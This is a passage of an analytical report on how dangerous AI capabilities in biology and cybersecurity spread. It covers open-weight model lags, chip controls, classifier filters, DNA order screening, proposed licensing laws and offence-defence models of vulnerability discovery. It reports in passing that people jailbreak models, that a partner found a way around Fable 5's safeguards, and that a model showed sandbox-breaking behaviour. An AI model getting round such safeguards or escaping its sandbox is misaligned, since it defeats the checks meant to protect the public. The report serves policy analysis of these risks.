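| February 2026 | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 144.9 | 35 billion | About 18 GB |

Within about three months of o3's release, anyone could download a model at this level, though running it took expensive equipment. After ten months, the Chinese company Alibaba had a model of similar ability that would fit in the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card if each parameter were stored in four bits. Such compression can reduce accuracy, and Epoch AI tested the version that Alibaba runs on its own servers, so a compressed copy might score lower. The scores are uncertain by several points, but the timing agrees with Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

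The score measures general ability, so the small model may not match o3 at every task, such as troubleshooting virology experiments. Less demanding forms of misuse became possible on cheap hardware earlier. Puri simulated disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns, and estimated that ten older data-centre chips, costing a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, would be enough to run any one of them.

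### Chinese models in American companies

Open-weight models spread quickly because ordinary businesses want them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes the evidence in the House committees' report. In August 2026, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

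It is hard to establish how widely these models are used. The committees warn that figures like OpenRouter's might "drastically understate" their use, because a company can run a downloaded model on its own machines without leaving a billing record. The figures may also overstate it, because people who use OpenRouter are likely to be comparing prices, and businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in its data. The 60% is a share of one marketplace, so it can't be read as a share of all American AI use.

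The report's three case studies cover large companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support, and *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Airbnb's chief executive called the model "fast and cheap". DoorDash authorized several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5. Cursor has since told the House committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

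None of this is misuse, and the committees worried mostly about security flaws and dependence on China, but it matters for how dangerous capabilities spread. Companies have a commercial reason to keep making capable models cheaper, regardless of concerns about danger. If a released model turned out to be dangerous, copies would already be on private machines that neither its developer nor a government could find.

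### How long is the adaptation buffer?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments cannot keep a dangerous capability scarce for good. They can track the most advanced AI because training it takes enormous computing centres. But to stop AI from helping a novice make smallpox, they would have to control a fixed level of ability, which becomes easier to reach every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

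Toner proposes using the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for its arrival. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had argued similarly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling the spread becomes less feasible as developers multiply, so society should also reduce the harm that a given amount of spread would do. Developers can make the buffer end later by delaying open releases, and better testing and forecasting can make it start earlier by revealing sooner that a capability is coming.

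The measured lags suggest that defenders now have about four to ten months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open equivalent, and up to a year before the capability runs on a home computer. The shorter period matters more for most attackers, because using an open model on someone else's servers is cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Home hardware matters more to attackers who fear that a hosting company would notice them. If a developer recognized the danger six months before release and told defenders, they would have perhaps 10 to 16 months in all, though they could have almost no time if the model were stolen.

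Institutions can take that long just to find out what is happening. The House committees opened their investigation in April 2026 and reported in November. Hong and colleagues began their laboratory trial with novices in June 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By then anyone could download Kimi K2.5, which had a higher general score than o3, one of the models in the trial. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for good evidence leaves people exposed.

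Repairing software is one of the quickest responses to a dangerous capability, but even that may be too slow. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public before users received them, so attackers could use them to target browsers that had not been updated. Organizations that update slowly are more exposed. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly observes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

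A buffer of four to ten months is enough time for a software company to search its own code for flaws, but hardly enough to pass a law, let alone replace the equipment in a country's hospitals or build vaccine factories. Those projects have to start before the capability appears, based on a forecast. Toner did not promise her strategy would work, and wrote that she would not like humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years.

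Her own example is a little more encouraging. She thought the buffer for AI that could help novices make known pathogens had already begun in April 2025. Based on the measured lags, it would have ended by about February 2026. But the laboratory trial found no significant improvement in novices' success at the core tasks, so the ability to answer questions about viruses may have spread more in that time than the ability to make one. Difficulties outside the model can give society more time than the lag suggests, at least until AI helps people overcome them too.

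### Why nuclear weapons stayed rare and DNA synthesis did not

Eighty years after the first atomic bombs, only nine governments have nuclear weapons. *How powerful AIs get cheap* attributes this to the high cost of enriching uranium, which fits Joy's point about raw materials. A state that enriches its own uranium also needs large plants that are hard to hide.

DNA synthesis, the making of genetic material to order, began as specialist work and is now a routine purchase for laboratories. Medical and biological researchers wanted it, so companies competed to make it cheaper. Scientists publish the genetic sequences of many viruses, so the designs are easy to copy. In the early 2000s, researchers rebuilt poliovirus using only its published genome. A buyer still needs laboratory skill, and a supplier can refuse a suspicious order.

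The biggest difference is whether each new user needs something scarce that stays expensive. Ordinary demand also matters, since millions of people have a legitimate use for cheap DNA or AI, while nobody outside a government has one for a warhead. Politics also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both feared it and worked together against it, and some countries that could probably have built the weapons decided not to. These agreements were easier to enforce because inspectors had plants and materials to look for.

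Training a leading AI model resembles developing nuclear technology because it takes huge numbers of scarce chips. Once the model's weights are public, AI is more like cryptography because a copy costs almost nothing. Hardware still delayed the spread of cryptography. Researchers published the RSA encryption method in the late 1970s, but consumers did not have computers powerful enough to run it until the early 1990s. The equivalent delay was about ten months for the level of AI ability that o3 had passed in April 2025.

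## Can access to dangerous capabilities be restricted?

Restriction works best at a bottleneck, meaning something an attacker needs that has few suppliers and is hard to replace. Uranium enrichment is the classic example. For AI and biology, the candidates are advanced chips, the weights of leading models, the services through which companies sell access to them, the text used to train them, and made-to-order DNA.

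Restricting a supply, such as advanced chips or synthetic DNA, helps only against people who depend on it. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, so chip controls can hold back a rival government. They do little about a lone attacker, who can run a small downloaded model on a gaming computer. Screening DNA orders may stop a lone attacker, but not a state that makes its own DNA.

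### Advanced chips

Few companies supply the chips used to train AI. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. Since 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a licence before selling the most powerful chips to China. Officials can refuse the licence, and they can put companies that break the rules on a blacklist called the Entity List.

Large numbers of chips can still reach China with official permission. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

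Restricted chips can also be smuggled. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply them to China. Commerce agents investigated it for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, but the government did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026.

Chinese developers could also rent computing time on restricted chips in data centres abroad, without importing them. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on November 16 to address this. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The AI OVERWATCH Act, proposed in Congress, would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

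Evasion on this scale takes money and willing intermediaries, so mainly states and large companies can do it. Despite the controls, Chinese developers' open-weight models trail the best closed models by only months. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can measure that. Even a perfectly enforced ban would affect misuse by individuals only indirectly, by delaying the next powerful open-weight model.

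### Model weights

A trained model's weights are stored in files, and a thief who copies them gets the result of very expensive work. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues described 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five levels of security, each designed to stop a more capable kind of thief. A company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

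A well-run company can reasonably hope to keep its model weights from ordinary criminals and most terrorists, but stopping a determined intelligence service is much harder. A state that stole a model might have good reasons to keep it secret, so the theft would not necessarily make it public. If the state did publish the model, though, the loss of control over it would be permanent.

### Filters and tiered access

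While a model's weights stay on a company's servers, every request passes through the company, which can refuse it. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, but Amodei concedes in his January essay that people can "jailbreak" any model, meaning trick it into answering anyway. In mid-2025 Anthropic therefore added classifiers, separate programs that detect and block material related to biological weapons even if a user has jailbroken the model.

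A filter strict enough to stop an attacker also hinders vaccine researchers and people who test networks for weaknesses. One answer is tiered access, in which the developer gives the public a guarded version of a model and gives organizations it has checked a less restricted one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes such an arrangement, with one underlying model released under two names on November 9. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes.

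Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block high-risk security work, such as writing programs that exploit software flaws, and most biology research. The user then gets an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocked requests doesn't confirm this, because blocks would also drop if the classifiers let more attackers through.

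Attackers are so rare that even an excellent filter will mostly block innocent people. If one session in a million is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly stopping 1% of the others, it will stop about 10,000 innocent sessions for every malicious one. Verifying users reduces this burden by letting many legitimate specialists work without the filter, but it also means trusting them. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, worked in a US Army biodefence laboratory and would probably have passed such a check.

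A few months earlier, the first Fable model had shown how hard it is to confirm that a filter works. Anthropic said more than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats all the safeguards), according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Within days, a partner the government trusted had found a way around the safeguards.

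The Commerce Department imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, though it disputed how serious the flaw was. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that CNN identified the partner as Amazon. When the department lifted the controls on June 30, neither side explained what technical changes Anthropic had made, so outsiders could not judge whether the filter had improved.

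Filters also cost money to run. In some of Anthropic's models, they account for close to 5% of the cost of inference (running the model for users). A company that spent $10 billion a year on inference could save up to $500 million by switching them off, and might win customers who were tired of false alarms. It would keep all the savings, while other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack.

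Amodei calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company is better off dropping its filters whatever its rivals do, but all of them could be worse off if everyone did so. When he wrote in January, some companies had no such classifiers, and nothing required the others to keep theirs. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, made a similar argument in October, saying that companies that put safety first risk falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Fear of lawsuits and scandal gives companies a reason to keep their filters, but it probably affects a famous company more than a small one with little to lose.

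### Open weights and training data

Filters and verification depend on the company being able to see requests, so they offer no protection once people run an open-weight model on their own machines. Those people can also undo the model's safeguards. Licence terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

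Another approach is to stop a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a training set and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtered models knew much less about those threats but performed about as well on unrelated tests. They were also more than ten times as resistant to attempts to restore the missing knowledge as models with safeguards added after training. This makes filtering one of the few protections that can still work after a model's weights are published.

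The filtered models in the experiment could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. They were also small, and a much more capable model might infer some of the removed material from the ordinary biology left in its training data. Filtering is likely to work better for biology than for hacking, because dangerous biology is a fairly distinct body of knowledge, while the ability to find software flaws comes largely from being good at programming. Open-weight developers can also choose not to filter their training data.

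Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. When they surveyed the rules in July 2025, the European Union had a voluntary code that advised developers to add safeguards before release. The United States, China and Britain had no enforceable rules specifically for advanced open-weight models. A company could publish a model after very little testing, even if another company had decided that a similar one was too dangerous to publish.

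### Made-to-order DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from its published sequence usually has to buy DNA, so the supplier can check the order. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, explains that a supplier compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common procedure. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" and warns that companies that skip screening may win the orders that others turn away.

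In October 2023, researchers led by Kevin Esvelt of MIT tested the system with the FBI's approval. They ordered DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that 36 of the suppliers shipped the fragments. An article on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's website says the team lightly disguised the orders and also obtained genetic material for the toxin ricin.

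None of those suppliers sent a complete virus, and none could tell what the others were selling. A buyer would still have needed the skill to turn the DNA into a working virus. Few of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial managed to do this with a harmless virus. Esvelt himself said that the 1918 strain might not cause a pandemic today. But screening is supposed to catch buyers before they reach the laboratory, and 95% of the suppliers let the orders through.

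Screening matters most for people who already have the skills, because they know what an AI model would refuse to tell them. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites Esvelt's estimate that about 30,000 people worldwide could assemble a pandemic-capable virus from scratch. That is a sixth of the 180,000 Sotos assumed in his model.

The benefit of better screening depends heavily on whether suppliers share what they find, because otherwise a rejected buyer can try another supplier. Suppose each of 38 suppliers independently refuses a dangerous order 95% of the time. The chance that all of them would refuse is 0.95^38, or about 14%, so a buyer who could try every supplier would have about an 86% chance of success. If the first refusal led to an investigation that stopped the buyer, that chance would fall to 5%.

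In the United States, federal policy on DNA screening covers science that the government funds. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that the system is workable but that Congress must extend it to other buyers.

The federal standard was due to change on October 13, 2026, to require suppliers to catch sequences with a dangerous function even if they don't resemble an entry on a list. AI can help design such sequences. On October 2, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) noted that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised on how to detect them.

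In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would make screening mandatory for every American supplier. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require checks on both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A California bill, AB 1864, seeks similar rules within the state.

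The British government published voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a Biotech Act in December 2025. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also discusses efforts in New Zealand.

### Licensing the release of AI models

A licensing system would require developers to get permission before releasing a powerful model. This is especially important for open weights, because no one can stop them from spreading once they are published.

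In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules for AI modelled on those for aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. They would assess four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with protections against political favouritism. Companies would also have to secure their model weights and promptly report serious incidents.

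As training costs fall, a threshold based on computation may catch a dangerous capability in an expensive model but miss it a few years later in a cheaper one. It could also miss specialized biological tools, which need far less computation. Amodei runs a company that the rules would cover, and large companies can usually bear the cost of regulation more easily than small rivals. That is a reason to let somebody other than the companies set the threshold and write the tests, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

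By December 4, 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Other main powers | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Binding safety standards, liability for developers, limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
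| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval required before every release of an advanced model | No Republican backer |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Least prescriptive of the three | No binding federal safety standards, and no Republican backer |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release. The earlier tests would help if a thief or an employee might misuse an unreleased model. But the 18-month delay is longer than the four to ten months that open-weight models have recently taken to catch up. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, so the government would have some power in the meantime.

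The US government has already controlled releases without such a law. Besides stopping Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports extensive safety testing but objects to "the government picking the customers". A White House task force, the SI Force, has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A law could at least specify what evidence justifies blocking a model and how a company can appeal, which would make favouritism harder.

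### Nonproliferation or resilience?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for restriction in the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They compare the most capable AI with the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which governments keep from terrorists by controlling access. Under their proposal, governments would track every high-end AI chip, as they do with enriched uranium. Companies would protect their models' weights from theft and equip the models with safeguards against malicious users.

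The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against nonproliferation in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same year. Like Toner, they think falling costs make it very hard to enforce. They add that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The same email persuading someone to click a link could be used for marketing or fraud. They therefore prefer to put defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and secure software.

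Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that restriction would make society less resilient. If only a few companies had powerful AI, everyone would depend on their decisions and security, and fewer people could study the models or build defences with them. The events of June 2026 give this argument some support. A flaw in one company's safeguards cut off defenders as well as possible attackers from two leading models, in some cases for nearly three weeks. Critics said the shutdown also gave Chinese open-weight developers time to catch up.

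Narrow access can also leave most defenders without help. In June, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives defenders access to its Mythos models, expanded from about 50 organizations to roughly 200. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability held by only 200 organizations "barely moves the needle" for the industry. Public access to Fable 5 did not fully resolve this complaint, because its filters also block some defensive work.

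Supporters of nonproliferation can reply that the email example doesn't apply to every danger. Millions of people have an innocent reason to ask for a persuasive email, but very few need detailed help with making a pathogen more contagious, and a company can check who those few are. They can also argue that resilience depends on defences that may not exist yet. Amodei expects safeguards to remain the main protection against biological attack for now, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccination and treatment require organizing huge numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is a reason to invest in public health, which would also help against natural epidemics and attackers who never use AI.

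The arguments for restriction and for openness are each more persuasive about some dangers than others. Restriction is easiest to justify where there are few legitimate users, one successful attack could be catastrophic and defence is slow, as with some work on pathogens. Openness is easier to justify where millions of people need the tool and can repair the damage from misuse, as with ordinary programming. Advanced hacking is harder to classify because many defenders need the same ability as attackers. The two policies are also partly compatible, since a government can require DNA screening and also build better hospitals. They conflict mainly over whether companies may publish the weights of the most capable models.

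### What happens if someone refuses to cooperate?

One AI company can undo the restraint of all the others. If ten developers restrict access to a capability and an eleventh publishes a model that has it, anyone can get it. The restrictions then only delay access until the eleventh developer catches up. The ten can lengthen that delay if the eleventh depends on them, for example by refusing to sell it chips or by stopping it from copying their models' outputs.

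A country that refuses to regulate DNA suppliers creates a similar gap, and AEI describes rapid growth in China's gene synthesis industry. But DNA has to be physically shipped across borders, and suppliers want foreign customers. Hopkins suggests that if the United States made screening a condition of selling there, many suppliers elsewhere would adopt it without a treaty. This condition would not affect a supplier that sold only in its home market.

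Governments also have more reason to cooperate on some dangers than on others. Amodei is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI but thinks biological weapons may be an exception, since even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks. A contagious disease could easily reach the country that had failed to prevent it. But a state that spies on others through their computers benefits from better hacking tools, so it has less reason to restrict them.

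The value of restriction depends on whether it permanently lowers the risk or only postpones it. Suppose that wide access to a capability creates a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, or 18.2% over twenty years. Keeping the capability scarce for the first six months would reduce the twenty-year risk to 17.8%, while DNA screening that halved the yearly risk for the whole period would reduce it to 9.5%. A six-month delay could achieve as much only if people used the time to build defences that kept working after the capability had spread.

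## Can defence keep up with attack?

Restrictions give people time to build lasting protection. How much they can build depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy attack is compared with defence at a given level of technology and spending. Military scholars first applied the idea to conquest. If a state had to spend $3 million on its army to defeat a neighbour that spent $1 million on defence, these scholars would put the balance at 3 to 1.

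Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, even if nobody invents anything new. A wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go round it, so doubling the spending to complete the wall makes it far more than twice as useful. France's fortifications, the Maginot Line, did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's plan of attack in 1940 took advantage of the gap.

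### Why growing investment may help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to flaws in software. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a program contains N flaws and each side searches at random. Attackers find A flaws and defenders find D. On average, defenders will also have found a fraction D/N of the flaws that attackers found, so the expected number of zero-days is A × (1 − D/N).

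If a program has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders search equally hard, attackers can expect 9 zero-days when each side finds 10 flaws, because the two lists hardly overlap. They can expect 25 when each side finds 50, which is the most they can get, 9 when each finds 90, and none when each finds all 100. Better search tools for both sides therefore help attackers until each side has found half the flaws, and help defenders after that. Attackers who outspend defenders have more zero-days along the way, but they too have none if defenders find every flaw.

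The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that a flaw is harmless once defenders know about it. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that relaxing the first assumption helps defenders. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows. The second assumption is doubtful because AI also writes a lot of new code. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) describes throwaway programs that AI writes on demand, whose flaws never appear in public databases.

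The third assumption is the least realistic, because somebody has to repair each flaw and users have to install the repair. If defenders repair only a fraction f of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, attackers have A × (1 − fD/N) usable flaws. If f is 90%, the turning point comes slightly later, when each side has found 56 of the 100 flaws, and attackers still have 10 usable flaws when both sides have found all 100. If f is below 50%, there is no turning point, and every improvement in search tools that both sides share helps attackers until there are no flaws left to find.

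In some contests, defenders may never gain the advantage, even if they respond immediately. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping one incoming missile, a ship that fires ten interceptors at ten missiles can expect two to get through. With a hundred on each side, it can expect twenty. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever launch enough interceptors to form a solid wall. They left pathogen attacks for later work.

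History is only a weak guide to how AI will affect the balance between attack and defence. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argued that new technologies seldom shift the balance much, based partly on a graph of conflict death rates with no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objected that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight. Attack could therefore become much easier without the death rate rising, as long as deterrence held.

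### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Cybersecurity in 2026 is the first large test of these ideas with capable AI on both sides. Early in the year, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. That was almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

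A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, soon did far better. Anthropic worried that such models would make large-scale attacks more likely, so it did not release Mythos to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that on April 7 Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies access to the model so that they could strengthen their defences. Partners in the programme, *Project Glasswing*, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike.

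Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, states that most partners had each found hundreds of serious vulnerabilities in their own software, and more than 10,000 between them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release. Anthropic's model also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, and worked out how an attacker could use it to set up a convincing fake bank website.

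Repairs came much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. Each repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repaired their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used a publicly available model to repair over 2,100 flaws.

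Anthropic expected the head start to be short. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The programme added organizations in power, water and healthcare, and Anthropic said it hoped to achieve "a permanent advantage for defenders". In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders could gain such an advantage only after finding and repairing most of the flaws in the software people use.

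### Who is winning?

Security organizations give each publicly recorded vulnerability a CVE number. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

These figures count discovered flaws, so the increase does not mean that software has become twice as dangerous. Some of the increase comes from databases adding old records. Many of the flaws were found by the people best placed to fix them. According to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026), Google's own staff reported 401 of the 433 flaws repaired in a July update to its Chrome browser.

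Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck says this share has stayed stable. Because the number recorded has doubled, twice as many are being exploited. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities by mid-November. VulnCheck had identified 884 in all of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

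Most of the increase seems to have come after June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reported nearly 500 in the first half of the year, or about 80 a month. The later total implies nearly 200 a month since then. The jump may partly reflect better detection, because a catalogue records when somebody listed a flaw, not when attacks began, as the tracking site Zero Day Clock points out. The site also does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because published records have grown partly as more organisations have been allowed to issue CVE numbers. The 1.4% is therefore a poor measure of whether defence is keeping up with attack.

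Evidence from the first half of the year was more reassuring. By July, the US government's list of exploited flaws showed no rise. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the same share as for other flaws. The typical time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation had fallen from 120 days to 80, but the share exploited on or before the day of publication had also fallen, from 29% to 23%. VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that AI was more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers exploit its flaws first, though the later figures make that conclusion less certain.

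The most quoted evidence that repairs are falling behind comes from Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its models found in open-source software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives Garrity's early November count of 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Only 15 of the fixes had appeared since September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

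The figure of 217 understates how many flaws have been repaired. Anthropic (2026) counted 629 on its dashboard that maintainers had repaired by November 2, whether or not they had answered the report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, and that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. Even so, 629 is 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported, far below the 50% at which shared search tools could begin to favour defenders.

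That comparison is rough, because many reports are recent and some are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still awaiting a decision. An unrepaired report may therefore pose no danger, while a repaired flaw can still endanger users who have not installed the repair. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that outsiders could not make sense of the data because Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so neither is neutral.

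The ledger also lists 1,654 findings as duplicates. Garrity counts these as a failure, because somebody else may find and repair a flaw while Anthropic's report is waiting. But the duplicates suggest that different searchers find many of the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe expected to help defenders. This overlap also means that an attacker with a similar model could find a flaw before it is repaired.

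None of these counts measures harm. A single flaw in widely used equipment can matter more than a thousand in obscure programs. Clubic describes the sabotage of refrigerators in about 700 French supermarkets, which France blames on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Investigators found one brand of refrigeration controller among the compromised equipment. When VulnCheck published 14 flaws in one of that brand's models, it saw the first attempt to exploit them 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes for that model in March.

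The counts also miss attacks that nobody notices and flaws that intelligence services keep secret. They suggest that neither attackers nor defenders are winning everywhere. Companies that can search their own code and update their users automatically seem to be getting better at keeping up with attackers, while people who depend on overworked volunteers or equipment that is no longer supported seem to be falling behind.

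### How AI weakened an encryption standard

RSA encryption depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that multiply to make a very large number. From 2020 until September 2026, the record for factoring one of the public RSA challenge numbers was 829 bits. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes how the record was broken twice that month. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on September 3 with the company's coding agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on September 19 with Claude.

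The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used idle machines. Weis said many organizations with large numbers of data-centre chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. AI can therefore weaken a protection within weeks by making a known attack easier to carry out, without any new mathematics.

Encryption is unusual in how easily defenders can respond to stronger attacks. By the standard formula for the best published factoring method, a 1,024-bit key takes roughly 30 times as much work to break as an 896-bit key. A 2,048-bit key, a common length today, takes tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit key. Using a longer key requires very little extra computing from its owner. But old devices may not support one, and switching to a longer key doesn't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Longer keys would also help much less if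 AI produced a fundamentally better way to factor numbers.

### Why biology is harder to defend

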